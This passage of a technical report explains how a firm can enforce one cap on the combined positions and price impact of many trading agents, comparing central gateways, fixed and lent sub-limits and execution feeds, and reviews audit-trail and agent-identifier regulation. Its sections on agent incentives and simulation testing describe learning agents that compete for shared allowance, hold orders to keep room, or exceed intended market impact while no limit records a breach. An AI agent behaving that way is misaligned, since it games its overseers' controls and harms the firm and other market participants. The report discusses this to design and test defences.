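lowest = Σ wⱼ(hⱼ − sⱼ).

With a limit of L, the highest and lowest positions the firm could reach as its orders fill both have to stay between −L and L. Suppose the firm holds 30,000 shares and has unfilled orders to buy 18,000 and sell 12,000. The highest position is 48,000 and the lowest is 18,000. Software that added the unfilled purchases to the holding and subtracted the unfilled sales would report 36,000, which is 12,000 too low if only the purchases fill.

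A limit on price pressure adds up trades instead of holdings. For purchases over a rolling hour, the total is

B = Σ vⱼ(quantity of j bought in the last hour + bⱼ),

where vⱼ is a weight for price impact, and sales have a similar total of their own. If the agents in the example have bought 35,000 shares in the last hour, B is 53,000, and a cap of 60,000 leaves room for 7,000 more. Subtracting sales from purchases here would make a round trip vanish from the count, although both halves of it pushed the price. In all these sums, buying a put counts as selling.

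An unfilled order has to stay in the total however old it is, because it could still fill. Once it fills, the shares stay in the total for another hour. If an agent places orders for 500 shares on each of three venues and plans to cancel the other two once one fills, the total should include all 1,500 shares. Cancelling an order or reducing its size should lower the total only once the exchange confirms the change.

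The software also has to check the total and update it in a single step. Suppose the total is 55,000 and two agents each try to buy 4,000 shares at once. If the software reads 55,000 for both checks before adding either order, both orders pass and the total reaches 63,000. The software should add the first order to the total before it checks the second.

### What the law requires

In the US, Rule 15c3-5 requires brokers to apply aggregate credit and capital thresholds before an order reaches the market, with finer thresholds by sector or security where appropriate. The SEC separates these thresholds from the controls on erroneous orders, which work order by order. The SEC's 2010 release adopting the rule adds that surveillance staff must receive execution reports immediately. These reports are required in addition to the check before the order, so a broker can't comply just by adding up its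 trades afterwards.

FINRA criticises firms that rely on several stand-alone control systems without considering them together. Its example is a firm that fails to assess one customer's excessive messaging across venues and ports (connections to an exchange).

The EU's requirements are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), the full text of RTS 6. The version kept in UK law requires firms to count every order towards their limits as soon as they send it. Firms must also block orders that risk breaching their own risk thresholds, with controls "where appropriate" on a client, an instrument, a trader, a desk or the whole firm. "Where appropriate" leaves some discretion, but a firm with a dozen agents buying the same share would struggle to explain why it had no firm-wide control.

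Neither law sets a maximum for price impact. A firm with plenty of capital could lawfully choose a capital threshold far above what a thinly traded share can absorb, so it has to work out its own cap on price impact.

After a flash crash in the Nordic markets in 2022, ESMA and national regulators reviewed pre-trade controls across the EU and found that most firms had built them into their trading, but that practices often differed and weren't always robust. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) covered ten firms that trade their own money and judged the pre-trade controls adequate at all of them. At some, nobody had clearly defined who was responsible for the controls. According to its *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), the FCA used attestations, which are formal confirmations from a firm, to make sure that two of the ten firms made improvements.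 The published findings don't mention whether any of the ten checks a total across all its algorithms against one cap before each order.

### One gateway for every order

A gateway is the program through which orders leave the firm for a venue. The FCA found that many firms run their checks there, so that an order that breaks a limit can't reach the venue. If every agent uses the same gateway, it can keep the firm-wide total. For each order, the gateway adds the quantity to the total and compares the result with the cap. It then either sends the order or subtracts the quantity and rejects the order. It updates the total again when orders are filled or cancelled.

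A single central check is the simplest design to get right, and it never leaves part of the limit unused in one place while an agent elsewhere needs it. Its main drawback is the delay over long distances. Light covers about 200 kilometres of optical fibre in a millisecond, so an agent beside an exchange 1,000 kilometres from the central check waits at least ten milliseconds for an answer. That wouldn't matter to a fund that trades over several hours, but a market maker that has to update its prices faster than its competitors probably couldn't accept it.

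If the central program fails, all new orders stop. This keeps the firm within its limit, but its existing orders remain in the market and it may need to cancel them. EU law requires a "kill functionality", which can immediately cancel any or all of a firm's unfilled orders on every venue. The cancellations need to reach the venues without going through the failed program. A standby program can take over, but only if it has a copy of every order the first one approved. Otherwise its starting total will be too low.

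### Fixed sub-limits

The firm can avoid checking each order with a central program by dividing the cap among its gateways in advance. Suppose the agents may buy 60,000 shares in any hour and trade through twelve gateways. Each gateway gets a sub-limit of 5,000 and checks its own orders. Since the sub-limits add up to 60,000, the total can't exceed the cap even if all the gateways lose contact with each other.

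The unused allowance can be large. Suppose the agents at each gateway want to buy either nothing or 10,000 shares in a given hour, with equal probability and independently of the other gateways. The firm could then buy an average of 30,000 shares an hour with fixed sub-limits, compared with about 53,000 with one shared total.

Computer networks have the same problem. *Cloud Control with Distributed Rate Limiting* (Raghavan, Vishwanath and colleagues, 2007) describes a provider with ten data centres that wants to hold a service to 100 megabits per second. If it sets the full limit at each centre, the service may use ten times as much. If it sets 10 megabits at each, the service will rarely get its 100, because demand is seldom spread evenly.

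Fixed sub-limits on positions also don't offset purchases and sales made through different gateways. An agent that buys 5,000 shares through one gateway and sells 5,000 of the same stock through another holds nothing, but it has used up both sub-limits. The firm can avoid this by sending all of an agent's trades in a given stock through the same gateway.

The US swap market has used both divided limits and a central check. Many interest-rate and credit swaps trade on electronic platforms, and a clearing broker guarantees each customer's trades. The broker has to screen orders against its limits before they execute, even though the customer may use several platforms. In one arrangement, the broker sends each platform a limit, and the platform checks orders against it. In the other, the platform asks the broker or a shared credit hub to approve each order before it executes. With divided limits,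 the broker has to choose between caps that are too tight on each platform and caps that together exceed its limit for the customer. A central check avoids that choice but adds a message to every order.

### Sub-limits that gateways lend to each other

A third design, from database research, keeps the local checks but lets unused allowance move between them. Barbará-Millá and Garcia-Molina (1994), in *The Demarcation Protocol*, give the example of two air bases that must keep at least 100 aircraft between them. Each base has 80 aircraft and a lower limit of 50, so each can send away 30 without consulting the other. Before one base can reduce its limit below 50, the other must raise its own by the same amount and report that it has done so.

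A cap on purchases reverses the directions. A gateway can safely lower its own sub-limit at any time, as long as it doesn't go below what it has already used. It may raise its sub-limit only after another gateway has lowered its own by the same amount. The following pseudocode adapts the protocol to any number of gateways. Each gateway finishes one block before it starts the next.

```
each gateway keeps:
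    limit    its current sub-limit
    used     shares bought in the last hour + unfilled buy orders
    seen     id numbers of transfers already received

ORDER to buy q shares:
    if used + q <= limit:
        used = used + q
        send the order to the venue
    else:
        reject the order
        send REQUEST(limit - used) to another gateway

REQUEST(their_room) from gateway j:
    my_room = limit - used
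    give = (my_room - their_room) / 2, rounded down
    if give > 0:
        limit = limit - give
        save the new limit and the transfer to disk
        send TRANSFER(new id, give) to gateway j

TRANSFER(id, amount):
    if id is not in seen:
        limit = limit + amount
        add id to seen
        save both to disk

CANCELLATION confirmed, or a purchase becomes an hour old:
    used = used - that quantity
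```

Suppose two gateways, A and B, each have a sub-limit of 30,000 shares. A has used 28,000 and B has used 12,000 when an agent at A tries to buy 4,000. A rejects the order and reports to B that it has room for 2,000. B has room for 18,000, so it gives up half the difference, 8,000, and lowers its sub-limit to 22,000. When the transfer arrives, A raises its own sub-limit to 38,000. Both gateways now have room for 10,000, so the agent can resubmit its order.

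While the transfer is on its way, the two sub-limits add up to only 52,000. More generally,

Σ limits + transfers in transit = L

at all times, so the sub-limits can never add up to more than L. Since no gateway uses more than its sub-limit, the firm's total can't exceed L either. If the network loses the transfer, 8,000 shares of allowance go unused until B sends it again. The order in which transfers arrive doesn't matter, because each contains an amount to add and not a new value for the limit. But a transfer that arrived twice would create allowance out of nothing, which is why the pseudocode checks the id. B also has to save its lower limit before it sends anything. If it crashed after sending and restarted with the old limit, both gateways could use the same 8,000 shares.

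Barbará-Millá and Garcia-Molina keep the safety rules separate from the policy for when to request allowance and how much to grant. The firm can change the policy freely, since a bad one only wastes allowance or messages. A gateway might request more while it still has some room, which would avoid the rejection in the example. When all the gateways are near their limits, it should wait before trying again, because repeated requests achieve nothing. It can also reserve borrowed allowance for the order that needed it, so that another agent's order doesn't use it first.

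In calculations for two computers with an assumed message delay of 100 milliseconds, the protocol outperformed two-phase commit, a standard method in which the computers lock the data and exchange several messages before each change. For small transactions that stayed within the limits, the protocol handled 563 a second, against 308 for two-phase commit. When every transaction first needed a change of limits, it took 228 milliseconds against 340. Because these figures were calculated rather than measured, the exact values mean little for a modern trading system. The advantage would still carry over, because it comes from sending no messages between the computers for most transactions.

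The guarantee holds only if orders alone can increase a gateway's use of its sub-limit. With options, a rise in delta can take a gateway over its sub-limit without a trade. The firm needs to leave a margin for this, for instance by using the highest delta within a plausible range of prices.

A cut in the firm-wide cap also can't always take effect immediately. If volatility doubles and the risk manager lowers the cap from 60,000 to 15,000, a gateway that has already used 12,000 can't return that allowance until the purchases leave the window. A disconnected gateway won't receive the instruction at all. The firm can make every sub-limit expire after a few seconds unless a central program renews it, so that an isolated gateway stops sending new orders. The other gateways should treat its whole sub-limit as used until it reconnects, because they can't check how much it bought.

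Raghavan and colleagues designed a looser way for separate limiters to share a total. Each one regularly sends its estimate of local demand to a few others. Every limiter adds up the estimates it has received and, if demand exceeds the limit, drops each packet of data with probability

(demand − limit)/demand.

If total demand is 150 and the limit is 100, every limiter drops a third of its packets, and about 100 get through. A related version, which divides the limit according to the number of active connections at each site, kept the combined traffic through 490 limiters close to 50 megabits per second.

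Such a method keeps the total near the limit on average, but outdated estimates let it exceed the limit for short periods. That does little harm in a network, where a sender can slow down and resend what was lost, but a firm can't take back 12,000 shares it has already bought. The method is therefore a poor choice for a hard cap on purchases. It is better suited to a firm-wide limit on messages, where a brief excess matters less, and would address FINRA's example of messages spread over several ports.

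### Trading first and stopping afterwards

In the fourth design, the gateways send orders without checking the firm's total. Exchanges and brokers send a copy of each execution report to a separate program, which adds up the trades and, when the total reaches the cap, signals every gateway to stop. The check doesn't delay any orders, and the firm can add it without changing its agents.

The agents keep trading while the reports and the stop command are on their way. With n gateways, r orders a second at each, q shares an order and a total delay of d seconds, they can exceed the cap by

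n·r·q·d = 12 × 10 × 500 × 0.2 = 12,000 shares.

That is 20% of a 60,000-share cap, assuming every order fills at once, which a limit has to allow for. The firm can compensate by stopping at 48,000 shares, but then it gives up a fifth of its allowance even on days when the agents trade slowly.

A feed of executions also leaves out unfilled orders. If each gateway has another 2,000 shares waiting in the market when the stop command arrives, up to 24,000 more may fill before the firm can cancel them, raising the possible excess to 36,000. The program should therefore cancel unfilled orders when it stops the gateways, and set its threshold low enough that the firm stays within its limit even if the cancellations come too late.

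Alerts to staff are much slower. The European Commission's regulation requires firms' monitoring systems to generate them within five seconds of an event. At the same rate of trading, the agents could buy 300,000 shares in that time.

A broken feed is the worst case. The total stops rising because no reports arrive, which looks the same as a quiet market, and the agents keep trading. To tell the two apart, the program that sends the feed should also send a short signal at regular intervals. If the gateways stop orders after one second without a signal and everything else takes 0.2 seconds as before, the agents can buy 72,000 shares that are missing from the total.

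| Design | Delay to an order | Unused allowance | When a link fails | Can the total exceed the cap? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One gateway | Trip to the central check | None | New orders stop | No |
| Fixed sub-limits | Almost none | Often large | Trading continues within each sub-limit | No |
| Lending between gateways | Almost none, unless a gateway has to borrow | Small | Trading continues within current sub-limits | No |
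| Copied feed | None | Safety margin below the cap | Trading continues uncounted unless a timer stops it | Yes |

The three "No" entries depend on fixed weights and a complete list of gateways. For most firms, a single gateway is best if the delay is tolerable, and lending is best if it isn't. A copied feed is still worth having as a second count, because the exchange's reports will include orders that the gateways' total misses, such as those an old program sends by a route that nobody included. EU law already requires firms to reconcile their own records with those of venues, brokers and clearing houses, and to do so in real time when those parties supply their information in real time.

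The firm can also check the price itself. FINRA's list of effective practices includes recording the market price when the first child order goes out and comparing the prices of later child orders with it, to monitor their cumulative impact over a short period. A firm could apply this check across all its agents. If the first purchase in the window came at $20.00 and the threshold were 1%, every gateway would pause buying at $20.20. Other traders will cause some price moves, so the check will sometimes stop agents that have done nothing unusual. But it doesn't depend on the firm having chosen the right weights.

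### Connecting the total to the agents

Including the remaining firm-wide allowance in each agent's observations lets it plan, for example by saving its purchases for a better price. If the gateways enforced the cap without giving agents this figure, an agent would have orders rejected for reasons it couldn't observe, and would learn to treat rejections as noise. Companies that want to count as independent can't share the figure, since it would reveal their trades to each other.

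Agents that can see a shared allowance may compete for it. An agent that buys early takes room from the others, so if the firm rewards each agent for its own profit, training may lead all of them to buy too soon. An agent could also learn to keep orders in the market just to keep its room. Guaranteeing each agent a small part of the allowance and sharing the rest would weaken both incentives.

The firm can also charge agents for the costs they impose on each other. In the earlier model, the market-wide part of the cost is k·Q², with k at $0.00000025. Suppose the other agents buy 50,000 shares in total and one more agent buys 5,000. The firm's cost rises by $131.25, from $625 to $756.25. The last agent pays only $68.75 of the increase through its own purchases, and the other agents pay the remaining $62.50. If the firm subtracts $62.50 from the last agent's reward, that agent learns from the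 full cost of its purchase. The charge covers only the firm's costs, not the effect on traders outside the firm, so the cap is still necessary.

**A joint mask.** An ordinary action mask can use the firm-wide total as an input, but it fails when agents choose simultaneously. Suppose 5,000 shares of allowance remain and two agents can each buy 0, 2,000 or 4,000. Each agent's mask permits a purchase of 4,000 because that fits the allowance, so together they could buy 8,000. A joint mask applies to combinations of actions, so it permits only the six of the nine possible pairs that total 5,000 or less.

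The number of combinations grows very quickly with the number of agents. Twelve agents with four actions each have 16,777,216. Letting the agents choose in turn and updating the total after each choice takes only 48 checks. The first agent in line has an advantage, so the order should rotate. Alternatively, each agent could receive a fixed share of the remaining allowance at the start of every step, and all the agents could choose simultaneously within their shares.

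A mask makes most rejections unnecessary, but the total can still change after an agent chooses an order and before the order reaches the gateway, so the final check has to be a joint shield at the gateway. ESMA recommends coding the parameters of hard blocks into the algorithm where possible. With a learning agent, that code should be outside the neural network, since retraining can change anything inside it.

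A joint shield can collect the orders of several agents for about a millisecond and decide on them together. If two agents each propose to buy 4,000 shares and the limit leaves room for only 5,000, the shield can cut both orders to 2,500 instead of accepting one and rejecting the other. It should accept, shrink or reject linked orders as a whole. If an agent tries to buy shares and sell futures as a hedge, blocking only the purchase would leave the agent with an unhedged short position.

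Orders that reduce a position need their own rule. A firm over its position limit should be able to sell, but selling everything at once could push the price down as far as the purchases pushed it up. The shield should therefore allow these sales up to the limit on price pressure. The EU regulation applies a similar principle to emergencies by requiring firms to be able to shut down an algorithm without creating disorderly trading conditions.

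Designers should train the agents with the mask and shield in place. An agent trained without them may have learned to rely on positions larger than the limits allow, and its behaviour under the limits will be untested.

### A test in simulation

Before deploying a group of agents, a firm can test whether training leads them to have a larger total impact on the market than its limits were meant to allow. The test needs a simulated market where prices respond to the agents' trades and the agents have every way to trade that they will have in practice, such as two venues linked by arbitrage, several accounts, and a future and options on the same share. The simulation should also run the firm's actual limit software, because a rewritten copy might not reproduce a fault in the original.

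The firm simulates the largest purchase its limits are intended to permit and records the average price change, I₀. It then trains all its agents together and saves their policies at regular intervals. For each saved version, it runs the simulation twice with the same random numbers, once with the agents and once without. The difference between the two prices is the agents' combined impact, I. The warning sign is I/I₀ rising above 1 during training while the software records no breach of any limit.

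Using the same random numbers twice saves a lot of computing. In the earlier example, measuring an impact of 0.2% against daily price moves of 2% took about 400 purchases. If the pairing cancels enough noise to reduce the standard deviation of the difference to 0.4%, the firm needs only 16 pairs.

If the ratio exceeds 1, the firm can find the gap by closing one route at a time and retraining. If the ratio falls back below 1 once the agents can't trade futures, the total either leaves out futures or gives them too little weight. The firm can also test the limit by changing the number of agents. When each agent has a separate cap of 10,000 shares, going from one agent to twelve can raise the total from 10,000 to 120,000. Adding a firm-wide cap of 60,000 should stop the total from growing after the sixth agent.

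The same simulation can test the enforcement software. In it, the firm should cut connections, delay the execution feed, restart gateways mid-transfer, and drop or repeat messages. It should then confirm that the total stays within the cap or, if the firm relies on a copied feed, exceeds the cap by no more than the calculated amount.

Two training runs with the same settings can produce different behaviour, so one good result isn't enough. If 20 independent runs all stay below a ratio of 1, the firm can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 14% of such runs would exceed 1. Results also depend on how well the simulated market imitates the real one. If the simulation understates the link between options and share prices, the tests will miss a strategy that depends on that link.

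The FCA's review suggests that many firms would have to improve their simulations first. Some used unsophisticated tests or too few market scenarios, and some left most market-conduct questions to post-trade surveillance. The FCA also told firms to keep up with cross-asset testing where relevant. It praised firms that begin live trading with small pilot orders, but a few small orders from one agent can't show what twelve agents do at full size. A firm could start the whole group under a low firm-wide cap and raise the cap in stages, each time comparing the price changes with those the simulation predicted.

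The firm has to repeat the test as its agents change. ESMA says firms should consider testing again after certain changes, including retraining a machine learning component. It also warns that small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. If an agent keeps learning while it trades, the firm could save its policy every night and rerun the test on it before the market opens.

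## What a single firm or broker cannot see

A firm that trades its own money can route every order through its own gateways and add them all up. A broker can't add up all of a client's orders, because the client may also trade through other brokers. Suppose a fund buys 60,000 shares of one stock through each of three brokers in the same hour. Each broker correctly counts 60,000 shares, which is just within its cap of 60,000. With 6 million shares traded a day and volatility of 2%, as in the earlier example, each would expect an impact of 0.2%. But the fund has bought 180,000 shares, for which the square-root law gives about 0.35%.

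Archegos Capital Management, an American investment firm, used swaps with several banks to make very large bets on the shares of a few companies. Each bank had records of its own swaps with Archegos but not of the total. When the firm collapsed in March 2021, the banks together lost more than $10 billion.

### Who has which data

Amaranth's move from NYMEX to ICE exposed the same gap between exchanges. The table also includes the clearing house, which stands between buyer and seller after a trade and guarantees that both sides meet their obligations.

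| | Has data on | Usually lacks data on | Can it block an order in advance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading agent | Its own orders and whatever its designer supplies | Other agents' orders | Only its own |
| Trading firm | Orders from all its agents and accounts | Other firms' orders | Yes, from its own agents |
| Broker | Orders that clients send through it | The same clients' orders at other brokers | Yes, if it handles the order |
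| Exchange | All orders in its own book | Orders on other exchanges and private deals | Yes, in its own book |
| Clearing house | Completed trades and its members' positions | Unfilled orders, and often the client behind a position | No, but it can demand more collateral |
| Regulator | Reports from many firms and exchanges | Trading outside its country or legal remit | No |

Only the regulator can connect a client's orders across brokers and exchanges, and it receives most of its data after the trading is over.

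### The US Consolidated Audit Trail

The most ambitious system for joining these records is the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), a database of orders in US-listed shares and options. In 2012 the SEC told the exchanges and FINRA to create it so that regulators could reconstruct what had happened in the market. By 2024 it was collecting 154 trillion events a year, according to the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving an Amendment to the National Market System* (2026). An event can be a new order, a quote, a change, a cancellation or a trade.

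Every broker and exchange that handles an order reports it under its own reference number. The CAT's operator links these numbers into a chain and gives the chain a single identifier. If a broker splits a parent order into 120 child orders and sends them to several exchanges, a regulator can trace them all back to the parent.

The CAT also gives each client an anonymous customer ID. The ID comes from a hash, which turns a number, such as a tax number, into a scrambled code. The same number always produces the same code, so a client with accounts at three brokers has one ID. Regulators could therefore find the fund's 180,000 shares without knowing its name. FindKnowDo's *SEC Approves CAT NMS Plan Amendments to Reduce Costs* describes a new table that connects these IDs to the account codes that brokers assign. Companies in the same group can still have different IDs, so regulators have to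 apply tests of common control to connect them.

If the fund trades on a Monday, the final links are due at 8 a.m. the following Monday. The operator has produced provisional links by 9 p.m. on the day after a trade, but the exchanges and FINRA proposed to supply these only when the SEC asks. The SEC granted similar relief in September 2025 and approved their wider cost-saving package, with modifications, in March 2026.

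Other recent changes reduced what the CAT holds. In January 2026 the SEC ended the reporting of clients' names, addresses and dates of birth, and required the deletion of those already in the database. RegAlert's *SEC Approves Amendment to NMS Plan to Further Reduce Costs* (2026) adds that the exchanges and FINRA may now delete data older than three years. Complicated cases can last longer. The Indian case against Jane Street concerns trading as early as January 2023 and was still before a tribunal in October 2026. US investigators in a similar case would have to save the relevant records early.

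The CAT doesn't cover futures, which the CFTC supervises, so it can't provide a total across shares, options and futures. In December 2024 it also stopped linking options market makers' quotes into order histories.

The customer ID may not last. The exchanges and FINRA asked for comments on abolishing it, and the SEC is reviewing the whole system, with comments due by 22 June 2026 (PolicyRisk, *SEC Probes Audit Trails*, 2026). Without the ID, regulators could still follow a single order from broker to exchange, but they would lose the automatic link between one client's orders at different brokers.

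### Large-trader reports

In US futures markets, brokers and clearing firms report large positions to the CFTC by 9 a.m. on the next business day. The reporting threshold varies by contract. The CFTC also collects information on who owns and controls the accounts so that it can combine related ones. But the reports show only end-of-day positions, so they leave out any position that an agent opens and closes on the same day.

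For shares and listed options, the SEC's Rule 13h-1 requires large traders to register for an identification number and give it to all their brokers. The rule applies to anyone whose trading reaches 2 million shares or $20 million in a day, or 20 million shares or $200 million in a month. Trading by companies the trader controls counts towards these thresholds, so the identification number can connect subsidiaries that have separate customer IDs in the CAT. If the SEC requests records of the trader's transactions, brokers must be able to supply them by the next morning.

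### Order data across EU borders

EU countries have their own market regulators, but the same share can trade on venues in several countries. According to a 2023 working paper of the Council of the EU, a national authority may have difficulty monitoring a share it is responsible for because much of the order data is in another country.

The EU's answer is Article 25a of the Market Abuse Regulation, part of a package of reforms called the Listing Act (A&O Shearman, *EC proposes MAR amendments on market manipulation indicators and defines scope*, 2025). According to the legal text in Better Regulation's *Article 25a Mechanism to exchange order data* (2024), authorities that supervise venues with significant cross-border trading had until 5 June 2026 to set up a mechanism for exchanging order data, and could delegate the job to ESMA. An authority that receives a request for data has to get them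 from the venue.

The venues had to be listed in a separate act, and Regulation Tomorrow's *Clarifications to the indicators of market manipulation and definition of scope* (2025) reports that the consultation on that act ran from 17 December 2025 to 14 January 2026. The European Commission's list covers only shares, so it doesn't help an authority compare share orders in one country with option orders in another. The act also updates the EU's indicators of market manipulation to account for algorithmic trading.

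The mechanism is meant to allow "ongoing and timely" exchange, but the data move only after a request, so an authority that has noticed nothing unusual in its own market may not know what to ask for. The US system collects everything in advance, which costs more but lets an investigator search across exchanges without asking each one for data.

### Why these systems can't block an order

The CAT, the large-trader reports and the EU mechanism help regulators detect and punish misconduct, which may deter some traders. They can't stop an order that would take a total over its limit. Knight Capital's faulty router did its damage in 45 minutes, and final CAT links would have arrived a week later.

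Checking every client's total across all brokers in real time would be a far larger task than running one firm's gateway. The CAT's 154 trillion events in 2024 would have averaged about 26 million a second if they had all occurred during regular trading hours. A central check could skip many of them, but every new order would have to wait for the check to finish, and a failure could stop the whole market.

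Brokers could instead divide a client's allowance between them and lend each other the unused part, as the gateways do in the previous design. They would need a shared client identifier and an agreed cap, and each time a broker borrowed, it would reveal something about the client's trading to competitors. More simply, brokers could ask large clients about their positions elsewhere, although the answers may be incomplete or out of date.

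### Agents that the public can use

In May 2026 the American retail broker Robinhood began letting customers connect their own AI agents to its platform through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for AI programs to use outside data and services. Each agent trades in a dedicated account and can spend only the money the customer puts there. Robinhood notifies the customer of every trade, and the customer can disconnect the agent at any time. At launch agents could trade only shares, but they can now also trade options and cryptocurrency.

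Customers had opened more than 70,000 such accounts by early July, according to The Information, which notes that the agents can trade without a person approving each transaction. Robinhood (2026) put the figure at nearly 100,000 in its second-quarter results, and an article on Mondaq, citing the company, gives a later figure of more than 150,000. The latest figure is only about 0.5% of the 28.7 million funded customers that Sci-Tech Today's *Robinhood Q3 2026 Earnings* (2026) reports for the end of September.

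The dedicated account limits how much of a customer's money the agent can lose, but not how much all the agents buy together. Suppose 3,000 of them, or 2% of 150,000, each buy $2,000 of the same small company's shares on the same morning, for a total of $6 million. If the stock normally trades $20 million a day and has a daily volatility of 4%, the square-root law gives a price impact of about 2.2%. This assumes that purchases by separate traders add up like purchases by one, which the study of Apple shares suggests but doesn't settle.

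Customers could produce this pattern just by copying the same popular instructions. Robinhood also plans a feature called Loops, which will run standing strategies in the background and trade when certain conditions are met. If thousands of customers choose the same condition, their agents may all trade at once.

Robinhood could notice the pattern in this example because it has the orders from all the accounts. It says in its launch statement that it does not "control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" the agents themselves (Robinhood, 2026), though it still has to check their orders under the Market Access Rule. But if the same 3,000 agents traded through ten brokers, each broker would have the orders from only about 300 of them. The CAT would contain all the orders, but under 3,000 unrelated customer IDs.

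### What an agent identifier would add

In October 2026 the CFTC's chairman, Michael Selig, asked whether markets need a "know-your-agent" rule, named after the know-your-customer rules that require financial firms to verify their clients' identities. Selig had earlier indicated that the agency would write rules on AI (Risk.net, *AI governance rules coming soon, says CFTC chair*). EconoTimes' *CFTC to Examine Super Intelligence Trading Agents at Oct. 28 Forum* (2026) describes plans for a public forum on how autonomous agents might operate in derivatives markets and what oversight might apply to their trades.

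An agent identifier would let a regulator group the same orders in another way. Take four orders to buy 4,000 shares each:

| Order | Client | Broker | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Client 1 | Broker X | Agent P |
| 2 | Client 1 | Broker Y | Agent P |
| 3 | Client 2 | Broker X | Agent P |
| 4 | Client 3 | Broker Y | Agent Q |

Each broker has orders for 8,000 shares. With a shared client identifier, the largest total for one client is also 8,000. Grouping the orders by agent gives a total of 12,000 for agent P. If P is faulty, the agent identifier also shows which clients and brokers to warn. A version number would help explain why many accounts changed behaviour on the same day.

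To aggregate agents' orders across firms, a regulator has to decide what counts as one agent. Two customers can use the same language model with opposite instructions, and agents built on different models can make the same trades because they follow the same signal. A useful record would need separate entries for the model, its version, the company that operates it and any shared strategy. The Model Context Protocol lets a connecting program supply its name and version, but the program's maker chooses the name, which needn't identify the underlying model.

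Some markets already have part of such a system. EU order records include a code for the algorithm at an investment firm that made the trading decision. That doesn't obviously cover a retail client's own agent that sends orders to the firm. A February 2025 circular from India's SEBI goes further and requires exchange-issued identifiers on retail investors' algorithmic orders. Investors who write their own programs have to register them only if the programs send orders above a certain rate. Thousands of slow agents can together buy as much as one fast one, so a rate threshold is a poor guide to the total.

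An identifier also wouldn't reveal who influenced the agent. Mondaq's article gives the example of an executive who tells an agent to keep shares in the executive's company below 25% of a £1 million portfolio, which contains £250,000 of them. The executive learns that bad results are coming and moves £200,000 of cash out of the portfolio. The shares are now about 31% of what remains, so the agent sells. The record would correctly identify the agent and the client but wouldn't show why the executive moved the cash.

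Even with an identifier, somebody would still have to choose a cap for agent P, give brokers the running total and decide which of its clients' orders to reject.

### Privacy, cost and false alarms

A database of everyone's trades is an attractive target for thieves and a powerful surveillance tool. The SEC's removal of names and addresses from the CAT shows that much of the aggregation can work without them. A regulator needs to know that two accounts belong to the same person, and can ask the broker for a name if the total looks suspicious. Hashing tax numbers is weak protection on its own, because American tax numbers have nine digits and a computer can hash all billion possibilities in minutes and look for a match. The system also needs a secret key that outsiders can't obtain.

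Cost is a stronger objection. In 2016 the SEC expected the CAT to cost about $55.8 million a year to run, but the original budget for 2025 was about $249 million. InvestmentNews' *SEC moves to cut costs for Consolidated Audit Trail after court setback* (2025) reports that a federal appeals court rejected the SEC's model for funding it. The dispute over who should pay matters to brokers because exchanges pass on part of the bill. An SEC notice (2026), for instance, describes an options exchange's proposal to charge its broker members for CAT costs from May to December 2026.

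The system's cloud fees fell from about $1.25 per million events in 2022 to $0.88 in 2024, and its budget for 2026 is roughly $156 million. But some of the later savings come from slower links and shorter storage, which make the data less useful. Adding an agent identifier to existing records would probably cost much less than building another database, but the identifiers would be of little use unless brokers verified them.

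False alarms are hard to avoid when a regulator searches for accounts that trade alike. 150,000 accounts form about 11 billion pairs, so even a test that wrongly flagged only one unrelated pair in a million would produce about 11,000 false alarms each time it ran. Agent identifiers would narrow the search. If the accounts used 500 agents, the regulator could total the orders for each one and look more closely only at totals large enough to move a price.

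If an alarm flags two strangers as conspirators because their agents run the same model, it is a false alarm. But if their combined orders are large enough, it may still be a good reason to ask the agent's maker or the brokers to slow the orders down.
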